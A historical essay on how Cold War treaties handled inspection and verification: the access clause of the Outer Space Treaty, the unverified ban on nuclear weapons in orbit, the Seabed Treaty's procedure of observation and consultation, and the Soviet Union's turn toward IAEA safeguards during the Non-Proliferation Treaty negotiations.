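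The American draft took its access clause from Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty and would have opened every station and vehicle on celestial bodies "at all times". The Soviet draft promised free access to the regions of celestial bodies but did not mention buildings or vehicles. However, it applied to the whole of outer space, while the American draft covered only celestial bodies. Several non-aligned and pro-Western delegations preferred the Soviet scope, and Goldberg accepted it. In return, the Soviet delegation agreed to consider the American provisions on access and reporting. Article XII thus seems to have been one of the concessions Moscow made to get a treaty of the scope it wanted.

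The Soviet delegation then accepted the access clause with amendments. It struck out "at all times" and added that visits would take place on the basis of reciprocity, at a time "to be agreed between the parties concerned". Goldberg replied that these changes would frustrate the right of access, and that the Antarctic clause had caused no difficulties in practice. The Soviet delegate called the amendments mere drafting changes, but they were clearly more than that, since a host could prevent a visit by never agreeing to a date.

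The Soviet delegation argued that a right of access should not be so absolute that a visit could endanger astronauts or interrupt their work. This was a reasonable concern, and Japan and Italy, which usually sided with the United States, proposed amendments to meet it. Goldberg himself later told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that lunar explorers would depend on their oxygen supply and life-support systems, and that the United States would not want a Soviet visit to put American astronauts at risk.

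Safety justifies warning and careful timing, but it does not require the host to agree to every date. The Japanese amendment kept "at all times" and only required visitors to take the greatest care not to interfere. On 3 August, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Seventieth Meeting* (1966), Goldberg offered to adopt the Japanese idea if safety was really the Soviet objection. Morozov answered that his government recognised the general principle of free access, but that the Americans had not suggested a practical way to apply it to space vehicles. He still wanted the parties to agree on dates in advance.

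The United Nations record of the New York session shows that by September the Americans thought the two sides still differed on substance only over access and reporting. They dropped the phrase "at all times" and proposed the sentence on notice, consultation and safety that became the second half of Article XII. The subcommittee quickly agreed on the wording.

| | American draft, June 1966 | Soviet amendment, July 1966 | Article XII |
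|---|---|---|---|
| Who may visit | States active on celestial bodies | States active on celestial bodies | Any party to the treaty |
| When | At all times | At a time both sides agree | After reasonable advance notice |
| Reciprocity | Not mentioned | Required | Required |
| Safety | Not mentioned | Argued in debate, not written in | Consultation and precautions |

The Soviet delegation withheld its formal consent until the two sides had settled a separate dispute over tracking stations. Moscow wanted any country that let one foreign state track spacecraft from its territory to offer every other party the same facilities. Negotiators resolved the last issues that autumn, and on 8 December President Johnson announced the agreed text, which he said "guarantees access to all areas and installations of celestial bodies". He overstated the guarantee, since access to installations depended on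 notice and reciprocity.

### What "reciprocity" meant

Delegates found at least three ways in which a requirement of reciprocity could undermine the right of access. A government that did not want to inspect others might claim that it did not have to admit visitors. Countries without a station on the Moon might have no right to visit anyone else's, which would have limited the clause to the two space powers. On the narrowest reading, a state with one station could visit only one of its rival's five. Dembling and Arons complain that the Soviet delegation never adequately defined reciprocity, although it had declared itself in favour of open access.

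On 3 August, Goldberg gave his own definition of reciprocity. A state would not have to make visits or own stations to have a right of access, but it could lose that right by refusing access to others. American representatives could therefore enter a Soviet station even if the Soviet Union had never asked to see an American one, but Moscow could turn them away if the Americans had refused Soviet visitors. Goldberg considered this an established principle of law that needed no mention. He agreed to include the word if all the delegations shared his interpretation and the rest of the article fitted it.

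He took the same position on advance notice. He had told the subcommittee that prior agreement to a visit implied "a sort of veto". He later assured both the General Assembly's political committee and the Senate committee that the final text gave the host no such veto. The purpose of consultation was to make a visit safe.

The drafting history supports Goldberg on the veto, because the Soviet amendment would have required agreement on the time of a visit and the final article requires only notice. His reading of reciprocity has weaker support, because Dembling and Arons write only that the delegations had "apparently" reached this understanding, and an American statement to senators could not bind the Soviet Union.

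Even without a legal veto, the host would have had considerable practical control. Visitors could hardly force their way through an airlock, and a crew could repeatedly cite safety as a reason to refuse them entry. According to *Bombs in orbit?*, a Space Review article based largely on papers in Johnson's presidential library, the American delegation accepted the limits because it believed that any attempt to use them to evade inspection would be obvious. This reasoning was partly right, since repeated refusals would make the other side suspect that something was wrong, but they would not reveal what was inside the station.

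No state is known to have invoked Article XII, and nobody has tested whether its conditions amount to a veto. Before 1985, only American astronauts had landed on the Moon, in six missions between 1969 and 1972. The Soviet Union landed only robots, and neither country built a station.

Before its first Moon landing, NASA considered how it could inspect a lunar facility if the government asked. Astronauts could reach only sites near the Moon's equator, would land within several hundred feet of their target and could then walk up to half a mile. But a camera in lunar orbit could photograph any spot on the surface and show objects about a foot across. Goldberg told the senators that it would be "immensely difficult" for the foreseeable future to do anything forbidden on the Moon without detection. If he was right, the United States lost little security by dropping the phrase "at all times".

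### Nuclear weapons in orbit

Article IV contains the treaty's arms control rules, which are much stricter for the Moon than for orbit. It forbids military bases, installations and fortifications, weapons tests and military manoeuvres on celestial bodies. In orbit around the Earth, it forbids only placing nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, so other military satellites remain legal. Both governments had already launched such satellites, and a wider ban would have drawn the subcommittee into the disputes that were holding up disarmament talks elsewhere.

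The Soviet delegation wanted to ban military equipment on the Moon altogether. Goldberg objected that rockets designed by the military would carry the astronauts. The final text allows the parties to use any equipment needed for peaceful exploration. An inspector who found military hardware at a lunar base would therefore have to judge what it was for, as in Antarctica. The Soviet side had again asked for the simpler prohibition, but this time it resisted the American terms for verifying it.

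The treaty provides for inspection on the Moon, where there were no weapons and no early prospect of any, but no article gives anyone a right to visit a satellite in orbit, where a weapon could matter within a few years. An American nuclear test in space in 1962 had already damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). The Soviet Union was developing the Fractional Orbital Bombardment System (FOBS), which would send a warhead of two to three megatons into orbit over the southern hemisphere and bring it down before it completed a circuit. Early-warning radars in the United States faced north. *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space diplomacy, dates one successful test of the system to two days before the Soviet ambassador signed the treaty.

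In 1960 President Eisenhower proposed that the United Nations verify all spacecraft launches, which would have allowed inspectors to look for weapons before they left the ground. In October 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union promised in a UN resolution to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, but Moscow agreed only on condition that nobody would inspect payloads before launch and that Washington would rely on its own national technical means. The treaty of 1967 made the promise binding but added no inspection to verify it.

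The United States shared responsibility for this gap. The Space Review reports that neither government proposed access to spacecraft in orbit, and that the American negotiators had instructions to abandon the talks if such access became a requirement. The likely reason is that the United States depended on its spy satellites for information about Soviet forces and did not want foreign inspectors near them. India and Italy proposed wider access in Geneva, but neither proposal was adopted. India suggested adding "outer space" to the access clause because states might one day build platforms there, but the other delegations do not seem to have taken this seriously. Italy proposed immediate access to the stations and "space vessels" of all states active in outer space, which would have included satellites if read literally.

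### How the United States planned to watch orbit

The Johnson administration had to explain to the Senate how it would know, without inspections, whether the Soviet Union was keeping its promise not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. It maintained publicly that American capabilities were "sufficient for national security". A memorandum of February 1967, written to prepare officials for questions from Congress, explained that the United States could very easily detect satellites in low orbits and was highly confident of seeing a satellite when it was launched, and that new radars and lasers on the ground would improve its coverage. It also acknowledged that it was hard to tell which satellites carried nuclear weapons, and that a disguised weapon might be impossible to identify.

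The Joint Chiefs of Staff had made the same point more bluntly in September 1966. They accepted the treaty but said they were "seriously concerned" that the United States could not verify the presence of weapons of mass destruction in orbit. They may also have wanted to protect their programmes, since a binding ban gave them an argument for the Air Force's planned Manned Orbiting Laboratory, which could have carried out inspections.

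The administration answered that a single bomb in orbit would not upset the strategic balance, and that a force large enough to do so would need many weapons and much supporting activity, which American satellites and radars would detect. This is a sensible argument about military advantage, but it changes what "verification" means, because the treaty forbids even one nuclear weapon in orbit and the United States could expect to detect only a large programme.

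Officials also worked out a legal case for inspecting satellites without permission. They argued that the treaty did not forbid a state to look closely at another's spacecraft so long as it did not interfere harmfully with peaceful activities, and that a bomb in orbit was not a peaceful activity. If there was strong reason to suspect a bomb, the right of self-defence would justify doing more than looking. There were few practical means of doing so. Gemini spacecraft had shown that astronauts could meet another object in orbit, but NASA warned that a satellite might be booby-trapped. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1967 by 88 votes to 0.

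In November 1967, a month after the treaty entered into force, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced that the Soviet Union had tested FOBS. He argued that the tests did not breach the treaty because they had not involved a warhead, the test vehicle had come down before completing an orbit, and the treaty did not prohibit development. Some members of Congress were angry, and State Department officials objected privately that nothing in the treaty limited the ban to full orbits. The department then adopted McNamara's position and went further, arguing that even a test with a live warhead would be lawful because a "true" orbital weapon would stay in space more or less permanently. The administration wanted Soviet help to finish the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and this probably influenced its reading of the Outer Space Treaty more than the wording did.

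No foreign inspector had a right to examine the test vehicle before launch, so McNamara's assurance that it carried no warhead had to rest on American intelligence and inference.

Article IV still has no verification mechanism. In 2024 the American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said publicly that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites. Experts met in Geneva in May 2026 to discuss how to check such a claim, and the lack of a mechanism was their starting point, according to the Secure World Foundation, one of the organisers. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* sets out their options, which include agreeing on interpretations of the existing treaty and gradually building customary law through declarations and state practice. The participants also discussed national technical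 means, but only a handful of countries have advanced systems for tracking objects in orbit.

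## The Seabed Treaty: observation first, inspection only by agreement

In March 1969 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty for the ocean floor that would have opened every installation there to foreign representatives, on the same condition of reciprocity as on the Moon. The United States declined. The Seabed Treaty, which both countries signed on 11 February 1971, gives each party the right to observe the others' activities on the ocean floor but not to enter their installations there.

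The treaty forbids its parties to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction on or under the seabed more than twelve miles from a coast. It also forbids structures designed specifically to store, test or use such weapons. According to SIPRI (1970), the negotiators agreed to treat submarines like any other ship, so a submarine carrying nuclear missiles may rest on the bottom without breaking the treaty. A vehicle that could only crawl along the seabed would break it if designed to use nuclear weapons.

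### What Article III allows

Article III, as printed in NTI's *Seabed Treaty* (1971), gives a suspicious state a ladder to climb.

1. Any party may observe the activities of other parties on the seabed beyond the coastal zone, provided that it does not interfere with them.
2. If observation leaves reasonable doubts, the suspicious state and the state responsible for the activity must consult each other.
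3. If the doubts persist, the suspicious state must notify all the other parties.
4. The states concerned must then cooperate on "such further procedures for verification as may be agreed", which can include inspection of the suspect object. States in the region may take part, as may any other party that asks, and the state that began the process must send the others a report.
5. If a serious question remains, a party may refer it to the UN Security Council.

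Physical access first becomes possible at the fourth step, where the suspected state can block it. That state has a duty to cooperate, so flatly refusing to discuss the matter would probably be a breach, but it can reject each procedure proposed. Even an agreed inspection might not allow entry, since, as SIPRI noted at the time, the text does not specify whether "inspection" includes it. The fifth step is little help against the Soviet Union and the United States, the two countries best able to break the treaty, because each could veto any action by the Security Council.

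The treaty allows inspection without the owner's consent only when the owner cannot be identified. A state that finds an unidentified object must first ask the parties in the region, and any other parties that might know, who owns it. If none of them can identify the owner, the state may inspect the object, but it must invite the neighbouring states to take part. A government that wanted to keep inspectors away from a secret installation would therefore have to admit to owning it. The treaty does not provide for an owner who comes forward after an inspection has begun, or who turns out not to be a party.

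### The 12-mile coastal zone

Inside the twelve-mile zone, the coastal state may place nuclear weapons on the seabed, and other parties have no treaty right to observe what it does there. An ally may also do so with the coastal state's permission, but only under the coastal state's territorial waters, which in 1970 might extend only three miles. In that case, only the coastal state could place nuclear weapons between three and twelve miles.

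From the start, the United States had wanted to keep the option of placing weapons in its allies' waters. *Telegram 75159 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* (1969), which explained the first American draft, told U.S. diplomats they could confirm this option if other governments raised it.

The zone could also be much wider than twelve miles. If a whole sea counts as a country's internal waters, the twelve miles start at the sea's outer edge, and the treaty does not cover anything behind that line. In October 1969 TIME reported that Moscow claimed the East Siberian Sea, the Sea of Okhotsk, the Gulf of Riga, and parts of the White Sea and the Black Sea.

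American officials believed that the Soviet wording would exempt extensive waters along almost the entire Soviet coast from both the ban and verification, according to the State Department's *Telegram 154165 From the Department of State* (1969). They proposed measuring from the low-water line everywhere. The final treaty instead adopts the rules of a 1958 convention on territorial waters, together with "international law", and Article IV adds that nothing in the treaty affects any state's claims. The treaty therefore left the status of the Soviet seas open. If Moscow's claims held, foreign observers would have no treaty rights in many of the waters closest to Soviet territory.

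### The Soviet offer of open installations

In August 1967 Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, proposed that the United Nations reserve the ocean floor for peaceful purposes. The military questions this raised went to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva, which the Soviet Union and the United States co-chaired. In July 1968 Moscow suggested ending all military use of the seabed beyond territorial waters. It also wanted missile submarines to stop patrolling within range of other countries' borders, but soon dropped the idea.

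The Soviet draft of 18 March 1969 would have banned all military objects on the seabed beyond twelve miles and opened all installations and structures to inspection by the other parties. The Soviet delegation argued that a total ban would make verification easier, because a state with nothing military on the seabed would not have to fear inspectors learning its secrets. The offer fitted the old Soviet doctrine that the extent of control should match the extent of disarmament.

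The American draft of 22 May banned only weapons of mass destruction and replaced access with observation and consultation. In the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Fourteenth Meeting* (1969), the American delegate, Fisher, explained why a rule written for the Moon would not work under water. Governments had renounced all territorial claims on the Moon, but they had many on the seabed, along with a growing number of scientific and commercial projects. Entering an installation at great depth and pressure would be dangerous and might require long preparation, great expense and equipment built for that type of installation.

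Fisher also thought entry was unnecessary, because a state that broke the treaty would not stop at one weapon, and other naval powers would notice a large programme. Observers could then look for hatches wide enough to launch a missile, sophisticated communications equipment, an airlock for a crew, or large parts that came off for maintenance. Fisher promised that if the United States asked for consultations, it would not drop them until it had satisfactory answers.

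The engineering argument seems to have been sincere, since it appears in nearly the same words in the confidential instructions of 13 May. It is less clear that it justified having no right of entry at all. If visits were difficult and expensive, they would be rare, but even a rarely used right might have discouraged cheating.

Secrecy was probably the other reason. The US Navy had listening devices on the ocean floor to track Soviet submarines, and *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, a Federation of American Scientists history, reports that Washington regarded them as essential to its defence. The Soviet draft would have banned these devices, but the American draft allowed them, so a right of entry would have let Soviet inspectors examine them. In September 1969 Washington accepted the phrase "right to verify" only on condition that it implied neither access to installations nor any duty to disclose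 activities that the treaty allowed. Soviet diplomats had long taken much the same position on the weapons they would keep under a partial disarmament agreement.

For five months, Moscow was asking for more inspection than Washington would accept. The Soviet Union would have given up little under its proposal, since SIPRI judged that it trailed the United States in military uses of the seabed. Most of the equipment that demilitarisation would have removed was American. The proposal was also popular with other governments. Smith (1969), the director of the American disarmament agency, admitted in *Talking Points Prepared for Secretary of State Rogers* that it had given the Soviets "a strong propaganda advantage over us". He was urging a quick reply to a new Soviet draft that gave up this advantage.

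### The compromise of autumn 1969

The new draft, dated 19 August 1969, accepted a ban limited to weapons of mass destruction. It provided for a "right of verification", but the Soviet side conceded that this would not include access to installations. Moscow had dropped its calls for full demilitarisation and open installations together, which was consistent with its doctrine. Publicly, the Soviet delegation said that banning the most dangerous weapons was the quickest way forward. An article on the talks in the Soviet journal *International Affairs* in January 1970 did not mention the change of position.

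In exchange, Moscow insisted on a coastal zone of twelve miles. The United States had proposed three. Fisher said the narrower zone would bring roughly two million more square miles of seabed under the ban. The Defense Department feared that giving up three miles would weaken the American case for free passage through straits in separate talks on the law of the sea. Smith answered that a zone drawn only for arms control need not affect those talks, and that most of America's allies preferred twelve miles. Washington accepted twelve miles, and the two governments presented a joint draft on 7 October.

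According to the record of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (the Geneva committee's name after it added members that summer), the Soviet delegate presented the draft as a successor to the Antarctic and outer space treaties. Each treaty gave inspectors less access than the one before. An observer in Antarctica could enter a station without warning, a visitor on the Moon had to give notice, and an observer on the seabed had to stay outside unless the owner agreed to more. In this case, the United States had insisted on the restriction.

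### What Canada and the other critics won

Most delegations found the joint draft inadequate. Canada and Italy complained that inspection would fall mainly to the superpowers, which alone had the means to search the ocean floor. India asked how anyone could verify the ban if a nuclear power did not have to disclose its activities or let anyone into its installations. Leonard, who now spoke for the United States, had already told the committee that states would have access in one sense, because the freedom of the high seas allowed them to go close to an installation. Critics pointed out that a coastal state could declare a 500-metre safety zone around certain installations on its continental shelf, the shallow seabed next to its coast. Leonard thought a violator was unlikely to declare one, since doing so would reveal where its secret installation was.

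Canada made the most detailed counterproposal, in a working paper that its delegate, Ignatieff, introduced in October 1969. A state that still had doubts after consultation would give notice that it wanted to inspect. If the owner did not cooperate, the first state could go to the Security Council. Ignatieff wanted access only as a last resort, but argued that without it the "right to verify" would not be credible. A country without undersea equipment could ask the UN Secretary-General to arrange help. Coastal states would receive notice of any verification on their continental shelves and take part in it.

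The superpowers disliked different parts of this plan. The United States would not promise to lend its scarce and expensive equipment to any party that asked. It also opposed giving notice to coastal states, fearing they would use the rule to interfere with ships on the high seas. The Soviet Union flatly rejected a role for the Secretary-General, citing the Congo, where it believed Western countries had used the United Nations for their own ends.

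The United States and the Soviet Union revised the draft three times. The version of 30 October 1969 mentioned the Security Council and provided for a conference to review the treaty after five years. The larger change came on 13 April 1970, when the Soviet co-chairman, Roshchin, handed Leonard the text reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram 1145 From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*. It contained most of the verification steps, including inspection "as may be agreed". The State Department's *Telegram 55038 From the Department of State* (1970) describes this as virtually complete Soviet acceptance of changes that Washington had proposed the previous autumn, and traces those changes to papers by Argentina, Canada and Mexico. So the United States, which had refused a right of entry in 1969, helped restore the word "inspection" to the draft, but in a form that let a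 facility's owner refuse it.

Canada welcomed the new text but regretted that it still left out international procedures and the Secretary-General, as the record of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament shows. The final draft, of 1 September 1970, partly met this complaint.

| What critics asked for | What the treaty gives them |
|---|---|
| Inspection on notice if consultation fails | Inspection if the states concerned agree on it |
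| Help for countries without undersea equipment | Permission to seek help, with no duty on anyone to provide it |
| A role for the UN Secretary-General | A general reference to "appropriate international procedures" within the UN |
| Notice to coastal states of verification on their shelves | A right to join in after doubts have led to consultation |
| Recourse to the Security Council | An explicit right, which UN members already had |

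The critics had turned a vague clause into a usable procedure. The right to join other states' consultations was a gain for small countries, but the critics did not win access without the owner's consent. SIPRI suspected that many critics cared less about the seabed, where nobody expected much need for verification, than about setting a precedent for more important treaties.

The UN General Assembly approved the treaty on 7 December 1970 by 104 votes to 2. El Salvador and Peru voted against it, and Ecuador and France abstained. Some Latin American governments claimed waters 200 miles wide and suspected that a treaty based on a twelve-mile zone would undermine their claims, which probably explains why El Salvador, Peru and Ecuador did not support it.

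### A treaty that suited both superpowers

Barry (1972), in *The Seabed Arms Control Issue 1967-1971*, called the affair "a superpower symbiosis", one that benefited both sides. The terms support that view. The United States kept its listening devices and missile submarines, much as a senior US Navy official had asked in October 1967. The Soviet Union kept a coastal zone closed to observers and was not required to admit anyone to an installation. Neither gave up a weapon it wanted, since both preferred submarines to launchers fixed to the ocean floor.

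Both governments also needed to show progress. They had promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to negotiate towards nuclear disarmament, and countries without nuclear weapons were waiting for results. Smith warned that without some success the Geneva committee, with its "limited membership and US/Soviet control", might face a challenge from the countries it excluded. A modest treaty would help the two co-chairmen keep arms control talks in a committee they could manage.

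Smaller countries gained less from the treaty. Most had no means of putting nuclear weapons on the seabed, so they gave up nothing by accepting the ban, but it did not stop a foreign power from placing conventional weapons or listening devices just beyond their twelve-mile zones. Canada had proposed barring foreign military activity from a further 200 miles, but the superpowers ignored the idea. The large vote in favour at the United Nations is weak evidence against Barry's view, because governments could think the treaty unfair and still prefer it to none.

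The treaty entered into force on 18 May 1972. No state is known to have used Article III beyond its first step, observation. The FAS account, which runs to the third review conference in 1989, mentions no consultation, inspection or appeal to the Security Council. The 1977 conference concluded that the first five years had shown the treaty to be effective, but a lack of complaints proves little, because nobody was eager to build the banned weapons. Nobody can count the observations either, because a ship on the high seas may examine the ocean floor without citing a treaty or telling anyone. As far as the record shows, Soviet officials never had to decide whether to let a foreign inspector into a seabed installation.

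## Soviet support for safeguards on other states and on its own allies

In January 1968, the Soviet Union and the United States agreed on a draft treaty that required international inspection of civil nuclear plants in every member state without nuclear weapons. This was fourteen months before the Soviet Union offered to open its seabed installations. Soviet diplomats had pressed for the inspections harder than American diplomats had. Their main target was West Germany, but the rule would also apply to East Germany, Poland and Moscow's other allies, though not to the Soviet Union itself.

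### How safeguards work

The IAEA, founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, audits states' nuclear material. Each state declares what uranium and plutonium it has and where. Each plant's operator records every delivery, shipment and loss, and the state uses these records to report to the IAEA. Inspectors then visit, compare the records with the reports, count the fuel and weigh or sample loose material. Between visits, numbered seals show whether anyone has opened a container or a reactor, and cameras film the ponds where used fuel cools.

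The central calculation is simple:

*missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30, it should have 110 left. If inspectors find 109, the missing kilogram may be a measurement error, residue in the pipes or theft. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so small errors matter in a large plant that handles plutonium in liquid form. They matter much less at a power station, where the fuel comes in solid assemblies that inspectors can count.

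IAEA inspectors have much less freedom than observers in Antarctica. A state can reject an individual inspector, it usually receives notice of a routine visit, and the inspectors do most of their work at agreed points in the plant. Under the original system they also checked little beyond what the state had declared, so they could miss a secret plant. Fischer, who was a senior official of the agency for more than twenty years, writes in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* that the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 raised doubts about whether safeguards were adequate.

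The IAEA's first safeguards rules, of 1961, applied only to small reactors. Kokeyev and Androsov record that the agency revised them in 1965, then extended them in 1966 to plants that extract plutonium from used fuel and in 1968 to plants that make reactor fuel. These rules applied to particular plants or shipments, usually because a supplier had insisted. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, safeguards apply to all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, and the IAEA approved a model agreement for this purpose in 1971.

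### From opponent to advocate

Moscow had proposed something very similar on 11 June 1947, when Gromyko presented a plan for an international commission that would periodically inspect uranium mines and nuclear plants in every country, including the Soviet Union. Its inspectors could enter any such facility, check the accounts, weigh and analyse the material, and carry out special investigations if they suspected a breach. Western governments rejected the plan in April 1948, partly because Moscow still insisted that a ban on atomic weapons take effect first.

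Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French scientist who helped draft the West's rejection of the Soviet plan, later wondered whether the West had missed a chance. He writes in *A forerunner of the NPT?* that the plan would have opened more of the Soviet Union to inspection than any later Soviet offer, and that it was stricter than the safeguards of 1968, which exempt uranium mines. But he concedes that Soviet leaders may have made the offer because they were sure the West would refuse it. When Western governments later adopted much the same method of control, Soviet diplomats did not remind them that they had once dismissed it.

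In the 1950s the Soviet Union was sceptical of safeguards. It distrusted President Eisenhower's proposal for an atomic agency, made in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, and joined the negotiations largely to keep the United States from dominating nuclear energy around the world. In the talks it supported India's objection that safeguards would apply to poor countries that needed foreign help but not to rich ones that could do without it, a position that gained Moscow friends in the developing world and had few drawbacks.

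Soviet officials understood the danger that safeguards were meant to prevent. Potter (1985), in *The Soviet Union and Nuclear Proliferation*, mentions a May 1954 document in which the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, warned that Eisenhower's plan might put more bomb material into circulation. Potter could not tell whether Molotov meant it or was looking for a reason to obstruct an attractive American proposal.

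The agency's General Conference voted on the first safeguards rules in 1960. The roll-call in the IAEA's *Atomic Safeguards* lists 43 governments in favour. Those against included India, Indonesia and Ghana, along with Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Bulgaria, Romania, and two Soviet republics with their own seats, Ukraine and Byelorussia.

American and Soviet views on safeguards began to converge in 1963, according to the IAEA. That June, its board provisionally extended safeguards to large reactors, those producing at least 100 megawatts of heat. Roland Timerbaev, a diplomat who negotiated the safeguards article, gives the fullest account of the Soviet side. He writes in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999) that the Soviet Union fully supported the revised system that the agency adopted unanimously in 1965.

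The Soviet position changed more slowly in the talks on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The first Soviet draft, of September 1965, did not mention safeguards. In March 1966 the Soviet delegate in Geneva said only that his government would be willing to consider them. By November the Soviet Union was proposing compulsory IAEA safeguards for every treaty member without nuclear weapons.

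By the following spring, the two superpowers had nearly reversed their positions. In April 1967 the Soviet representative at the IAEA suggested a committee to make safeguards more effective. The United States instructed its representative to ask for a delay, because it considered an open examination of the subject "rather premature" while the treaty was under negotiation.

### Why Moscow changed sides

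Timerbaev puts fear of West Germany first among the reasons for the Soviet reversal on safeguards. Soviet leaders saw a growing nuclear industry in a country that had invaded theirs a generation earlier, and they wanted foreign inspectors there. He cites the memoirs of Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, who gave the same reason. A January 1967 foreign policy paper, approved by the Politburo, called for an agreement denying nuclear weapons "in any form" to West Germany and other countries without them.

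In September 1966 I. D. Morokhov, who led the Soviet delegation to the IAEA, privately told Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, that West Germany was the main Soviet concern. Onderco's *Czechoslovakia in the Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament* describes a 1963 memorandum, found among Czechoslovak papers, on Soviet aims in the treaty talks. According to the memorandum, the most important aim was to keep the West Germans from controlling nuclear weapons.

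Fear of West Germany does not explain the timing, however. In 1956 and 1957 Moscow was already warning publicly that West Germany would use Euratom, the new West European atomic agency, to get a bomb. But it kept opposing IAEA inspection, which would have been an obvious remedy, until 1963.

The break with China fits the dates better. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union helped China's nuclear programme without the strict controls that the United States placed on its own exports. Quester finds it hard to believe that this aid did not speed up the Chinese bomb, first tested in 1964. Potter dates the tightening of Soviet export policy to 1958, and notes that Mao's apparent indifference to nuclear war during the Taiwan Strait crisis that summer increased Soviet fears. While the alliance lasted, a general campaign against new nuclear powers would have insulted China. By 1963 the quarrel was public,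 and Moscow no longer had to avoid offending China.

Moscow's allies noticed this motive. In 1963 Khrushchev was ready to accept a treaty that would have allowed NATO a nuclear-armed fleet with multinational crews. According to the Wilson Center's *If one tightens the screw to the limit*, a study of Soviet minutes, the Polish leader Władysław Gomułka accused him of caring more about stopping a Chinese bomb than about keeping nuclear weapons from West Germany. Polish and East German objections helped defeat the idea.

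Safeguards could not restrain China, which was close to a bomb and would not have admitted inspectors. But having lost control of one customer, Moscow had good reason to want inspectors at the next. Potter cites evidence that Soviet accounting at home was also loose in the mid-1950s, so a plant manager could have diverted bomb material without the central authorities noticing. He also cites another scholar's view that Khrushchev knew the risk of lax exports and accepted it for political gain. If so, Moscow learned less about the danger of such exports than about how little gratitude they earned.

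Moscow probably dropped its opposition to safeguards in 1963 because of China and the better relations with Washington that followed the Cuban missile crisis. It then became insistent on them because it was worried about West Germany. By 1967 it was also worried about Israel, which had a reactor from France, and India, which had just fought Pakistan and watched China test a bomb. Quester thinks the Soviet Union sincerely wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of the Middle East and South Asia, though it was always willing to use the treaty to embarrass the West German government.

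### Article III and the quarrel over Euratom

Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty has four parts. Each member without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards on all material in its peaceful nuclear activities. No member, including those with nuclear weapons, may supply nuclear material or specially designed equipment to a country without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply to the material. Safeguards must not hamper economic development or trade. Countries must conclude agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States". They must start talks within six months of the treaty's entry into force and finish within another eighteen months.

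The awkward phrase about other states took most of 1967 to negotiate. Euratom then had six members: Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany. It had inspected its members' plants for almost a decade, and they did not want outside inspectors as well. They feared industrial espionage, and the head of France's atomic energy programme had objected in 1964 that IAEA inspectors might come from any country, "like Russia".

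Soviet diplomats called the Euratom system self-inspection. William Foster, the director of the American disarmament agency, privately sympathized with this objection and told President Johnson in December 1966 that Moscow could not accept a system in which America's allies inspected one another. Another American official warned that other regions would copy Euratom, creating a "Sovatom" and an "Arabatom". But Washington had backed Euratom for the sake of European unity and could not easily abandon it.

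| Proposal | What it required | Who would check Euratom countries |
|---|---|---|
| American draft, August 1965 | Cooperation in applying safeguards | The IAEA or an "equivalent" body, meaning Euratom |
| Soviet text, November 1966 | Compulsory safeguards | The IAEA |
| American text, November 1966 | Compulsory "international" safeguards | Left open |
| American text, March 1967 | IAEA checks on Euratom's system, to be agreed within three years | Euratom at first, then the IAEA if the two had not agreed |
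| Agreed text, January 1968 | An agreement with the IAEA, made alone or with other states | Left to a later agreement between the IAEA and Euratom |

West Germany rejected the March 1967 proposal. Junior diplomats found a solution during an excursion to a mountain above Lake Geneva. Timerbaev suggested to his American counterpart, George Bunn, that countries could negotiate with the IAEA singly or as a group. Euratom's members could then sign together, and the treaty would not have to mention Euratom or decide how the two inspectorates would share the work. A colleague had found the idea in a recent treaty banning nuclear weapons from Latin America, so neither superpower had to present it as a concession.

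The delegations agreed on a text by September. To make it easier for their governments to accept, they sent it to Washington as "Roshchin's plan", after the Soviet delegate, and to Moscow as "Foster's plan", after the American one. This almost backfired when the American ambassador discussed the text with Gromyko in Moscow and each man attributed it to the other's side.

West Germany won further changes. One American revision dropped the reference to safeguards on nuclear installations, leaving only the material inside them. The Soviet delegation protested but then accepted it, reasoning that inspectors would have to enter a reactor to check its fuel. The preamble endorses the use of instruments at "certain strategic points", which West Germany hoped would mean fewer visits by inspectors. Two senior State Department officials suggested turning the safeguards obligation into a recommendation,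 but the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Atomic Energy Commission opposed the idea. Johnson wrote to the West German chancellor in December urging him to accept, and the two superpowers presented the complete draft on 18 January 1968.

The Soviet Union prevailed on the main point, that Euratom could no longer be the sole judge of its own members, and a French journalist declared it the winner. But Moscow had settled for less than it first demanded. Euratom kept its inspectors and signed an agreement with the IAEA in 1973, under which the two bodies shared the work of inspection. The Soviet foreign ministry had decided that this was tolerable, partly because France, Belgium and the Netherlands did not want a German bomb either and would watch West Germany themselves.

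The bargain fitted the old Soviet doctrine that control should be in proportion to disarmament. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons altogether could expect their nuclear industries to come under complete control. On this reasoning, the nuclear powers owed no inspection because they were giving up none of their weapons. Non-nuclear countries found this less persuasive, and in June 1967 Secretary of State Dean Rusk suggested to Gromyko that both superpowers open their civil reactors to inspection to reduce the resentment. Gromyko answered that the matter had nothing to do with the treaty. The United States and Britain made the offer without the Soviet Union that December.

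### Eastern Europe under inspection

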